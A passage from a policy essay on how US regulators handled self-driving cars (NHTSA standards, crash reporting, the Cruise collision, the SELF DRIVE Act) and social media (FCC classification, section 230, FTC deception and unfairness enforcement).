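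NHTSA issues safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts. Each standard must serve safety, be practical for manufacturers to meet, and be stated in objective terms. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale. If a car later proves to have a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and, since 1974, repair it free.

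The agency can also exempt a limited number of cars from a standard. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists four grounds: economic hardship, a new safety feature at least as good as the standard, a low-emission vehicle, and a car that is as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

The requirement for objective terms has been a serious obstacle. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back part of a rule on airbags and similar devices because NHTSA had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that defeats like this led the agency to shift from writing standards to ordering recalls, which are easier to defend in court. The same requirement makes it hard to write a standard for good driving.

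### A car without a driver

NHTSA regulates the vehicle, while the states license drivers, register cars, write traffic law and regulate insurance. This division is workable when a person is driving, since NHTSA can deal with bad brakes and the states with drunk drivers. But driving software is part of the vehicle and also does the job that states license people to do. In February 2016, NHTSA told Google that it would interpret "driver" in its standards to mean the self-driving system when a car had no human controls.

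In principle, this greatly expanded what NHTSA could regulate without any change in the statute. Careless driving becomes a fault in a product, and the agency has dealt with faulty products since 1966. But it had no standard for how well a car drives, and still has none. The brake standard, for example, tests how quickly a car stops. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed adapting that standard for driverless cars but treated whether the car brakes at the right moment as a separate question, according to the law firm Covington's survey of federal policy (2026).

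Self-driving cars are a less clear case than drones because they had two early regulators with different powers, the states and NHTSA, and it isn't obvious which came first. Nevada passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2011 and licensed a Google test car in 2012, and California had rules for testing by 2014. NHTSA's first policy statement on the subject, in 2013, was only advisory, but its binding safety standards already applied to every car that Google modified.

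### Fifteen items, then twelve

In September 2016 DOT issued its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which presented driverless cars as having benefits well beyond safety. The White House (2016) promoted them as a way to reduce congestion and carbon emissions. The policy asked manufacturers to complete a safety assessment covering 15 areas, which the trade magazine Automotive Fleet listed. Most concerned engineering, such as crashworthiness, cybersecurity and what the car does when a system fails. The list also included privacy, registration and certification, and ethical considerations, by which DOT meant how manufacturers program cars to handle "conflict dilemmas on the road". According to CLEPA's *US Government publishes Automated Vehicles Policy*, a summary by the European association of car-parts suppliers, companies would send NHTSA's chief counsel an assessment of each system by the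 time the system was ready for public roads.

The successor, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, came out a year later and covered 12 areas. It dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification, and shortened "data recording and sharing" to "data recording". It also said that companies did not have to submit an assessment or wait for anyone before testing or selling their systems. DOT's announcement described the shorter list as a revision of "unnecessary" design elements. This is a weak explanation for removing privacy, since two months earlier GAO had found that NHTSA's role in protecting the data cars collect was unclear and had recommended that the agency define it.

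The president changed between the two documents but the Vehicle Safety Act did not, so the Act can't explain why NHTSA listed privacy one September and dropped it the next. It may explain why privacy was so easy to remove. Binding standards have to serve motor vehicle safety, so NHTSA could include privacy and ethics only in a nonbinding document, and its next leaders could take them out without a rulemaking. The FAA refused for years to consider privacy at all, whereas NHTSA included it in its guidance for a year and then removed it.

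### What counts as a crash

NHTSA began to use its binding powers systematically on automated driving in June 2021, when it issued Standing General Order 2021-01. The order requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. Before 2021, NHTSA heard about such crashes from journalists, the police or companies that chose to report them.

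A crash is reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the original order, companies had one day to report a crash in which someone died or was taken to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed a tow. They reported less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly.

An amendment in April 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Companies also no longer had to report minor crashes of driverless cars that cause less than $1,000 of damage, or Level 2 crashes whose only serious result is a tow. NHTSA explained that it had seldom followed up on these crashes, or that the automation had probably contributed little to them.

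The order seems to serve its own purpose well. Between June and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, NHTSA's questions to companies since the amendment had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

But companies have to report only if somebody or something has been hit. They don't have to report a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station, or one that runs a red light without causing a crash. They also don't have to report how far the cars drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the 517 crashes. A company that doubles its fleet may report more crashes even if each car is driving better. Kaminski worried that regulators overlook harms that are hard to measure. Stopped cars would be quite easy to count, but NHTSA doesn't count them because it designed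 the order to find defects that cause crashes.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. It braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the impact as a collision from the side and tried to pull out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

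The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop and did not provide the full footage until 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown everything. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were not safe to operate on public roads and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

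NHTSA had no permit to suspend, because under self-certification it had never issued one. In mid-October it opened a defect investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and in November Cruise recalled all 950 cars to change their software. The crash-reporting order also let NHTSA penalize Cruise, whose first reports had left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision. In November 2024 it also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000.

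The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for money. Cruise's CPUC permit for paid driverless rides depended on its DMV permit, so those rides stopped too. The commission then pursued Cruise for misleading it about the crash and settled for $112,500 in June 2024. Cruise reportedly settled with the injured woman for $8 million or more, several times what the public bodies collected in total. This somewhat supports Dickinson's view that general law was ready for new technologies, at least when the injury is severe and it is obvious who is at fault.

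Dragging a pedestrian is the kind of harm that the Vehicle Safety Act describes, yet the state DMV did more about it in three weeks than NHTSA could. The DMV could stop the cars because they had needed its permission to operate. States therefore address harms that NHTSA leaves out, and also hold a power over physical safety that Congress never gave NHTSA.

### Harms without a crash

San Francisco's fire department was complaining about driverless cars by 2022. During 2023 it recorded dozens of incidents in which the cars blocked fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. The city had no power to stop them, because California gives control over driverless cars to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides at all hours.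 A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

In 2024 the state legislature passed a law, in force since July 2026, that lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area and gives the company two minutes to direct them away. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. A binding rule thus took about two years to pass and four to take effect. NHTSA took up the same problem in 2026, but only as a subject for voluntary guidance.

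Congestion has received less attention from regulators, though the 2016 policy had promised to relieve it. San Francisco's voters approved a tax on ride-hailing in 2019 that also covers fares in autonomous vehicles. It raises money for transport but does not limit the number of cars. A bill to give California's cities more control over robotaxis failed in 2024. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city complained to the federal government after self-driving cars were caught up in traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctioned during a power cut.

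Robotaxis also film the street continuously, and the police sometimes ask for the footage. No federal rule limits what a company may record of passers-by. The FTC took action against General Motors in January 2025 for selling data about drivers' locations and habits. However, that case concerned a company's customers rather than passers-by.

As with drones, the federal government moved faster when the concern was foreign surveillance. Also in January 2025, the Commerce Department barred Chinese and Russian technology from connected cars, partly because it could send data abroad.

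Disabled access comes up in the debate as both a benefit and a harm. A blind person who can't drive may gain a great deal from a robotaxi, but a wheelchair user may be unable to get into it. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids transport companies to discriminate, but it does not require them to buy ordinary passenger cars that can take a wheelchair. The CPUC goes a little further by requiring driverless passenger services to report on wheelchair-accessible rides. It can require this because it regulates the transport service, not only the vehicle. The *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, includes a section on automated systems for securing wheelchairs.

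Job loss among drivers is the clearest example of a harm that nobody has addressed. California's legislature voted in both 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill each time. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks have since met pushback, including litigation, as they move from testing to deployment. DOT has promised to work with companies and unions on the transition, but the promise is not binding. The Vehicle Safety Act only partly explains this gap. In California the obstacle was political, since Newsom had the authority to sign the bill.

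### Exemptions and the first performance standard

In April 2025 DOT announced its AV Framework, which aims to keep automated vehicles safe on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. Much of the resulting work involves revising old standards that assume a human driver. For instance, NHTSA has proposed that cars without manual controls need no windscreen wipers, and that a label now required on the driver's side should go on the left in cars that have no driver's side.

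NHTSA announced a larger package on 30 July 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. It allowed Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, although they have no steering wheel or pedals and do not comply with parts of eight safety standards. The agency also invited public comment on new guidance, the first major update since 2017. The guidance covers dealing with emergency responders, remote assistance and how a car should behave after a crash, which Cruise's software had got wrong.

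Zoox needed an exemption because of its car's design, which has no steering wheel. Waymo, which dominates the market, did not need an exemption for its current fleet because it puts its software into vehicles that still have steering wheels. NHTSA's control over a robotaxi before it reaches the road therefore depends largely on whether the car has manual controls, and has little to do with how well it drives.

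The Zoox exemption moves NHTSA closer to licensing. Besides permanent conditions, a company receives an operational authorisation suited to what its system can do now, and the agency can change that authorisation as the system develops or problems appear. NHTSA relied on a clause that lets it grant exemptions on whatever terms it considers appropriate. This resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, in which officials put an old rule to a new use.

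The public-interest test also allowed groups to raise concerns that the safety standards don't cover. Covington reported that the American Foundation for the Blind and other disability groups supported Zoox's application, while organised labour was critical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* predicted that an exemption would create high-quality jobs. These groups could bring access and employment to a vehicle-safety agency's attention only because Zoox had applied for an exemption.

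NHTSA has also started work on a standard for the driving itself. It announced the rulemaking in March 2026, and the July package added a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for it. A binding standard is therefore probably years away. In June the agency withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme proposed at the end of the Biden administration. Companies had suggested that few would join, and safety advocates had objected that a voluntary programme was not comprehensive enough. Two days before the withdrawal, the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving, which has no legal force in the country unless NHTSA writes its own rule.

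Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risk* (2016) used NHTSA's inaction on autonomous vehicles to illustrate the race between regulators and industry that Callander later described. Wansley blamed the regulators' slow start on administrative law, which requires an agency to have a lot of information before it can justify a rule. Wansley proposed that agencies impose temporary bans and organise experiments to learn about the risks sooner.

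Ten years later, Wansley looks right about the delay, which the objectivity requirement helps explain. But the prediction that industry would use its strength to defeat rules needs amending. The industry has grown, and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) lists Amazon, Ford, General Motors, Uber, UPS and Waymo among its members. Yet carmakers have been arguing for national rules, partly because a federal rule can displace state rules.

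### The SELF DRIVE Act

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy argued for a national standard when he announced the framework, saying, "We don't want 50 states with 50 standards." A car has to cross state lines, and a company can't sensibly write different driving software for Nevada and California. Few states have the engineers to judge such software. State highway officials agree that vehicle design, construction and performance are a federal responsibility, but want states and cities to remain the main authorities on the rules of the road, according to *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* in AASHTO Journal, which their national association publishes.

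Representative Bob Latta's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go beyond that division. The January draft would require a manufacturer to write a *safety case*, a documented argument with evidence that its system is safe. The safety case would have to show, among other things, that the car can respond to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses and obey traffic law. NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not have to approve it before the car went on sale.

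Under the bill, once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state or city could enforce a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of its automated vehicle. States also could not require manufacturers to report the crashes that the bill covers. States could still enforce rules identical to the federal ones, and injured people could still sue under common law.

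The version that a House subcommittee took up in February added a list of powers that states would keep, including traffic law, registration, insurance, environmental law and congestion management. States could also continue to regulate how vehicles operate, as long as the rules were unrelated to an automated vehicle's design, construction or performance.

That proviso matters in a case like Cruise's, where the DMV suspended the company because it judged that the cars performed unsafely. Under the bill, a company in the same position could argue that its safety case protected it and that the state had overstepped by regulating performance. California might answer that it had stopped Cruise from operating its cars, not from selling them, and a court would have to decide. The fire department's complaints would raise a similar difficulty, since a car that blocks a fire engine is both a traffic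 problem and a software failure.

The bill would improve federal information in one respect, by making manufacturers report their mileage every quarter for at least five years. It would also extend the deadline for reporting crashes from NHTSA's five days to 20 in the January draft and 30 in the February version. Neither version has a section on privacy. An earlier SELF DRIVE Act, which passed the House in 2017 but never the Senate, would have required manufacturers to have a written privacy plan for data about owners and occupants. The 2026 versions instead call for a review of the Commerce Department's rule on foreign technology in connected cars.

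The states' best reply is that the bill is premature. A single national standard may be a good idea, but none exists yet, and the bill would restrict state action on the basis of a document that the manufacturer writes and certifies itself. *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (Legis1, 2026) reports that Democrats on the subcommittee similarly objected that the bill would displace state safety authority too early. The objection seems right, because the argument for uniformity applies to requirements for the software, while the states have mostly used permits to decide whether a particular fleet should be on their streets. If they lost that power before NHTSA had an equivalent, nobody could quickly do what the DMV did in October 2023.

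The subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Representative Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she expected the parties to agree on a framework eventually, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). In May the full committee voted 48 to 1 to approve the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes the section on wheelchairs. The SELF DRIVE Act was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress.

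DOT has left the states' powers alone for now. Its national strategy, published in September 2026, reaffirms the old division in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, according to Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. The strategy also notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may be evidence of a safety defect, so state police could find problems for NHTSA to investigate.

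Federal law may preempt state rules on driverless trucks before it does so for cars. In May a House committee approved a highway bill, with one member of each party voting against it. The bill would set federal safety requirements for driverless commercial vehicles and let DOT's trucking agency override some state rules. It would also require a person on board automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, but would give other truck drivers no such protection. In November Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee next, rejected calls to abandon the bill and start again, according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

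## Social media: why the FCC stood aside and the FTC policed broken promises

The FTC, which had spent most of the twentieth century on monopolies and false advertising, came to regulate Facebook and YouTube. The FCC had looked like the natural agency to do so because it regulates telephones and television. Social networks carry messages between individuals, as telephones do, and show video to mass audiences, as television does.

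### Transmission and the services that run over it

By the 1960s American businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and the FCC had to decide how much of this counted as telephone service. In 1980 it settled on a distinction between basic services, which move information, and enhanced services, which also store or process it. The FCC regulated basic services but not enhanced ones, because it did not want rules written for a telephone monopoly to apply to a competitive computer industry.

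Congress adopted much the same distinction in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A *telecommunications service* transmits information the user chooses between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. Companies that provide one are common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. An *information service* offers a way to store, retrieve, process or publish information over telecommunications. A social network stores posts, ranks them and chooses who sees them, so it is an information service on almost any reading.

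The long dispute over net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers should treat all traffic alike, was about how to classify broadband. The FCC changed the classification in 2015, 2017 and 2024, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband was an information service. Platforms stayed outside the FCC's rules throughout. In 2015 the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog petitioned the agency to make websites such as Google and Facebook honour users' requests not to be tracked. The FCC dismissed the petition, saying it did not intend to regulate the companies whose services run over the network.

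A year later the FCC required broadband providers to get permission before using customers' browsing histories for advertising. The rule did not apply to Facebook, which could track people across much of the web. Congress repealed the rule in 2017, before its main provisions took effect.

The FCC's categories also affected which companies the FTC could regulate. The FTC Act exempts common carriers, so the FCC kept social networks under the FTC's authority by leaving them as information services instead of treating them as carriers.

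### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two court decisions had given early online services a reason not to moderate content, because a service that did so was in more legal danger than one that did nothing. In 1991 a judge held that CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because it did not review what it carried. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards.

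Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Act. Its main provision bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A second provision protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. The protections have exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, and Congress added one for sex trafficking in 2018. In the same section, Congress declared a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

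From 1997 onwards, courts read the main provision of Section 230 broadly, so people harmed by a post could sue its author but usually not the platform. The provision does not protect a platform's own statements, such as its privacy policy, so a platform could still face legal action if it lied about its own conduct.

A feed's design falls between the two, since the company writes the ranking software but other people make the posts it ranks. Courts have become more willing to treat design as the company's own conduct. In August 2026 an appeals court rejected a section 230 defence by Meta (Facebook's parent company), Google, TikTok and Snapchat, and let more than 3,000 lawsuits over addictive design go ahead (Mion, 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits over child social media*).

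The First Amendment would have limited the FCC even if Congress had given it authority over platforms. The Supreme Court has let the agency regulate broadcasters more closely than newspapers because broadcast frequencies are scarce. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court declined to extend that reasoning to the internet. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the justices agreed that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards. They left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behavior.

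These obstacles make it hard to blame the gap on the FCC alone. The agency first drew the line between transmission and services, but Congress wrote it into law in the same Act as section 230, when legislators were already thinking about the internet. The evidence that Congress chooses the framing is stronger here than for the FAA, which was interpreting a definition of aircraft much older than the drone.

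### The attempt to bring in the FCC

In May 2020 Twitter attached fact-checking labels to two of President Trump's posts about postal voting. Two days later Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to ask the FCC for rules interpreting section 230. In July the department petitioned the FCC to narrow the kinds of material a platform could remove with legal protection, define good faith, and specify when a platform's own editing made it responsible for a post.

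The FCC's general counsel, Thomas Johnson, argued that the agency had the power to do this because section 230 is part of the Communications Act, which authorises the FCC to make rules to carry it out. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the section, disagreed. They told the FCC that Congress had written it for courts to apply and had not meant the agency to have a role.

FCC chairman Ajit Pai announced in October 2020 that he would begin a rulemaking. Michael O'Rielly, a Republican commissioner who had expressed doubts about the idea, had already lost his renomination. But Pai never proposed a rule, and said in January 2021 that he did not have enough time to finish one. President Biden revoked the executive order that May.

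Even a successful rule would have done little about most complaints against social media. The petition dealt mainly with platforms removing too much content, and it did not address privacy or children's compulsive use. An FCC interpretation would also carry less weight today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

### The two tests at the FTC

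Congress created the FTC in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 added the power to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It left these terms undefined because it expected any list of bad practices to soon be out of date. The FTC has jurisdiction over most of the economy, and it needed no new law to pursue a website. *The Overton Window and Privacy Enforcement* (Solow-Niederman, 2023) calls the FTC an "accidental privacy regulator".

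For *deception*, the FTC must show three things:

1. A company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

For *unfairness*, it must show three different things:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
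2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Congress put the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence but may not make it the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

Deception is usually much easier to prove than unfairness. If a company promised not to sell its users' data and then sold it, the FTC can hold the company to its promise without explaining why selling data is bad. To prove unfairness, the FTC must argue that an injury is serious and weigh it against the benefits, which is more likely to divide the commissioners.

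### The children's advertising fight

In 1978 FTC staff proposed banning all television adverts aimed at children too young to understand that adverts are meant to sell, and adverts for the most sugary foods aimed at somewhat older children. The proposal relied heavily on the FTC's authority over unfair practices, because a truthful advert could still take advantage of a six-year-old. The Washington Post's editorial board warned that the ban would make the agency "a great national nanny" (Keith Fentonmiller, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Techdirt, 2026).

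Food companies, advertisers and broadcasters fought the proposal, which became known as KidVid. Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, briefly closing the agency, and passed the FTC Improvements Act of 1980. The Act barred the FTC from issuing the children's advertising rule, or any substantially similar rule, on grounds of unfairness. It also suspended the agency's power to make any advertising rule on those grounds. In December 1980 the FTC issued a policy statement that narrowed its definition of unfairness to roughly the test Congress later enacted.

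The 1980 Act restricted rules about advertising. It did not stop the FTC from bringing unfairness cases or apply to websites that sell personal data, yet the agency became wary of using its unfairness authority in general. Solow-Niederman attributes much of this caution to the memory of losing money and authority because of KidVid. Other scholars give more weight to ideology. Luke Herrine argues in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* that for four decades officials of both parties thought consumer protection meant helping people make informed choices, because they believed competitive markets would then protect them.

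The two explanations probably reinforced each other, since an agency whose leaders trust markets has little reason to risk another fight with Congress. Both imply that the FTC chose to address fewer harms than its mandate covered. The FAA could argue that its statute did not allow it to protect privacy, but the FTC had a broad statute and used the narrower half of it.

In 1990 Congress addressed part of the KidVid problem by limiting advertising on children's television to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends. It assigned enforcement to the FCC. The limits do not apply to video apps on a child's tablet.

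### Privacy as a kept promise

The FTC became interested in online privacy in the mid-1990s and at first encouraged websites to regulate themselves. In 1998 it surveyed some 1,400 sites and found that most collected personal information, but only 14 per cent told visitors anything about what they did with it. The agency pressed companies to post privacy policies. Under this approach, called *notice and choice*, the company explains its practices and the user decides whether to accept them.

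The FTC first tested this approach in 1998 against GeoCities, a service on which people built their own web pages and joined themed neighbourhoods. The company had told members that it would not share certain information without their permission, but the FTC alleged that it had disclosed that information to marketers. GeoCities settled without paying a fine and agreed to post a clear notice of its practices. The FTC had asserted binding authority over something close to a social network six years before Facebook existed, and it had treated privacy as a question of whether the company told the truth.

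The FTC could not charge a website with breaking a privacy promise it had never made, and no general federal law required websites to have a privacy policy. California began requiring commercial sites to post one in 2004. Few companies could ignore Californians, so the state law gave the FTC many more promises to enforce. Section 375, the drone provision Congress passed in 2018, also relied on the FTC to enforce privacy policies, but it did not require drone operators to have one.

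Facebook came under an FTC order in 2012. The agency alleged, among other things, that the company had made information public after users had marked it as private, given apps more data than they needed, and shared data with advertisers after promising not to. Seven of the eight counts alleged deception, and the other alleged that changing users' privacy settings retroactively without their consent was unfair. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their settings and to undergo outside assessments for 20 years. The FTC imposed no fine because it generally cannot impose civil penalties for a first violation of section 5.

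The FTC can seek civil penalties when a company violates an order. In 2018 journalists reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly through an app that their friends had installed. The FTC concluded that Facebook had misled users about how much control they had over such sharing. It also alleged that Facebook had asked users for their phone numbers as a security measure and then used the numbers for advertising. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had obtained.

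The new order required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance regularly and could face penalties for a false certification. Facebook could no longer use phone numbers for advertising if it had collected them for security, and it needed consent for new uses of facial recognition.

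Under the settlement, Facebook could still collect very large amounts of data, combine them to target advertising, and rank posts to hold users' attention, provided it reviewed and described what it did. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the settlement for reasons like these. They seem to have been right that the order did not change Facebook's business model. But the case was about broken promises, and a court might not have given the FTC control over Facebook's business as a remedy.

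### What the children's privacy law covers

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) imposes duties whether or not a company has made a promise about privacy. It covers operators of websites and online services directed to children under 13, and other operators who know they are collecting personal information from such children. Operators must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing the information. The FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation. In 2006 it obtained $1 million from the social network Xanga, which had let children sign up after they gave a birth date showing they were under 13.

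The law stops protecting children when they turn 13. Markey, who sponsored it in the House and later pressed the FAA about drones, has said he wanted a higher age but 13 was the best he could get. COPPA is also a law about data, so if a parent consents, or the service collects no personal information, it does not restrict what the service shows a child or how long it keeps the child watching.

Many platforms responded by banning children under 13, and many children lied about their age to join. A service can often avoid the law if it does not actually know that a user is under 13, which gives it some incentive not to find out. In 2026 the FTC tried to reduce this problem with a policy statement on when companies may keep data solely to verify a user's age.

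### A truthful feed and a tired teenager

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a video app until two in the morning on most school nights. The company truthfully discloses in its terms of service that the app selects each video to keep users watching, plays the next one automatically, never runs out of videos, and times its notifications to bring users back. She accepted the terms without reading them.

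A deception claim fails at the first element because the company has misled nobody. If it had run an advert telling parents that teenagers found the app easy to put down, an accurate sentence deep in the terms would not have excused the advert, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a company creates. Keeping quiet about internal research on lost sleep might count as deception, but in *International Harvester*, a 1984 decision about tractors, the FTC chose to treat pure silence as a question of unfairness. COPPA does not cover the girl because she is over 12.

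An unfairness claim would be stronger, because lost sleep and the illness it may lead to could be substantial injuries, and a small harm to very many people can count as substantial. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional and other subjective harms are not ordinarily enough. The agency would also need evidence that the feed caused the harm, since teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time on their phones. An experiment that removed autoplay for some users and measured their sleep would be much more useful than a survey showing that heavy users sleep badly.

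The company would then reply that she could have avoided the injury by closing the app, and it could point to its truthful terms as a warning. The FTC would probably answer that she is 15, her friends are all on the app, and its designers worked hard to make closing it difficult. The most contentious part of the case is how far a teenager can reasonably resist software built to hold her attention.

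Finally, the FTC would have to weigh the benefits. The company may well win if the FTC compares the whole app with no app, because the benefits then include entertainment, friendship and a free service. But the girl would lose very little if the same app had no autoplay after midnight, so the claim looks stronger against a specific feature than against the feed as a whole.

Advocates have made this argument to the FTC. In November 2022, 21 groups led by Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy asked the agency for a rule against design features that manipulate minors into spending excessive time online, according to Common Dreams (2022). Their *Rule Making Petition to Prohibit the Use on Children of Design Features* (2022) argues that these features cause substantial injury, including harm to mental health. Tech Policy Press' *With Congress Failing to Act, the FTC Must Protect Kids*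 argues that the agency's existing power over unfair practices is enough.

They have a reasonable reading of the statute, but courts could find that the feed is protected speech, particularly if it follows the company's own editorial standards. Even an FTC victory might not achieve much. A first violation still brings no civil penalty, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual method of recovering money for consumers. The most likely result would be an order to change the design.

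### Which half of the law can change?

Solow-Niederman examined the 147 privacy and data-security complaints that the FTC filed between March 2013 and March 2023. She found that 86 (59 per cent) alleged deception alone, 15 alleged unfairness alone, and 23 alleged both. Most of the rest relied on other statutes.

The count overstates how much deception dominated the agency's serious work. Fifty of the deception complaints accused companies of falsely claiming to take part in an international privacy programme, and the FTC often settled these in batches. Of the other 97 complaints, 36 (37 per cent) alleged deception alone. But the FTC was cautious when it alleged unfairness. Half of the 38 complaints that alleged unfairness focused on data security, where the agency could point to established industry practice. Ten of the 15 that alleged only unfairness involved areas that people already regarded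 as sensitive, such as finances, children's information or the inside of the home.

In a separate essay, *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*, Solow-Niederman argues that the FTC's success with deception may have made that doctrine harder to change. The agency earned its legitimacy by building each case on earlier ones, much as judges develop the common law, so it can change the doctrine only gradually. Unfairness had fewer precedents because politics had limited its use, which left new commissioners freer to use it ambitiously. This is close to Pierson's argument about increasing returns, but it unexpectedly implies that the power an agency has neglected may be the easiest to redirect.

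Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, set out to use that power. *After Notice and Choice* (2025), by Khan, Samuel Levine and Stephanie Nguyen, describes her term as a paradigm shift from disclosure towards substantive limits on what companies may do with data. Levine had run the agency's consumer protection bureau and Nguyen had been its chief technologist, so all three were assessing their own work. But the cases they cite do go beyond broken promises.

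In 2022 the FTC sued Kochava, a data broker, for selling location data that could reveal people's visits to clinics, places of worship and domestic violence shelters. In 2024 a judge allowed the unfairness claim to proceed. That year the FTC also alleged that the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app, acted unfairly by marketing it to teenagers despite knowing that it exposed them to bullying. The resulting order barred the company from offering the app to teenagers, according to *Khan, former FTC officials say they left 'durable blueprint' for digital privacy* (Swift, 2025).

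The closest case to the video feed example is probably the FTC's action against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which settled for $520 million in 2022. The FTC alleged that turning on voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers was unfair because it put them in contact with strangers. The agency treated a default setting as the source of an injury, regardless of what the company had disclosed. However, harassment by a stranger is easier to recognise as an injury than staying up too late.

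Angel, in *From Privacy to the Data Economy*, agrees that the FTC's approach changed but dates the start of the change to 2019, when Slaughter began arguing within the agency for a wider view of the harms that data can cause. Angel draws on 112 FTC documents from 2018 to early 2025 and concludes that Khan accelerated a change already under way. That change still came more than 20 years after GeoCities, which supports the modest version of the claim that a first regulator keeps to its framing. It also came under the same statute, which shows that new officials can break with that framing without waiting for Congress.

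### The staff study of 2024

In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Snap and Reddit, to answer detailed questions about their data practices. *A Look Behind the Screens*, the staff report published in September 2024, found that companies collected vast amounts of information about users and even non-users, could keep it indefinitely, and in many cases treated teenagers like adults. When users asked for their data to be deleted, some companies only removed identifying details and kept the rest.

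Besides privacy, the staff discussed how systems that favour whatever gets the most engagement could harm young people. They included addiction among the harms that self-regulation was failing to prevent, and called for legislation.

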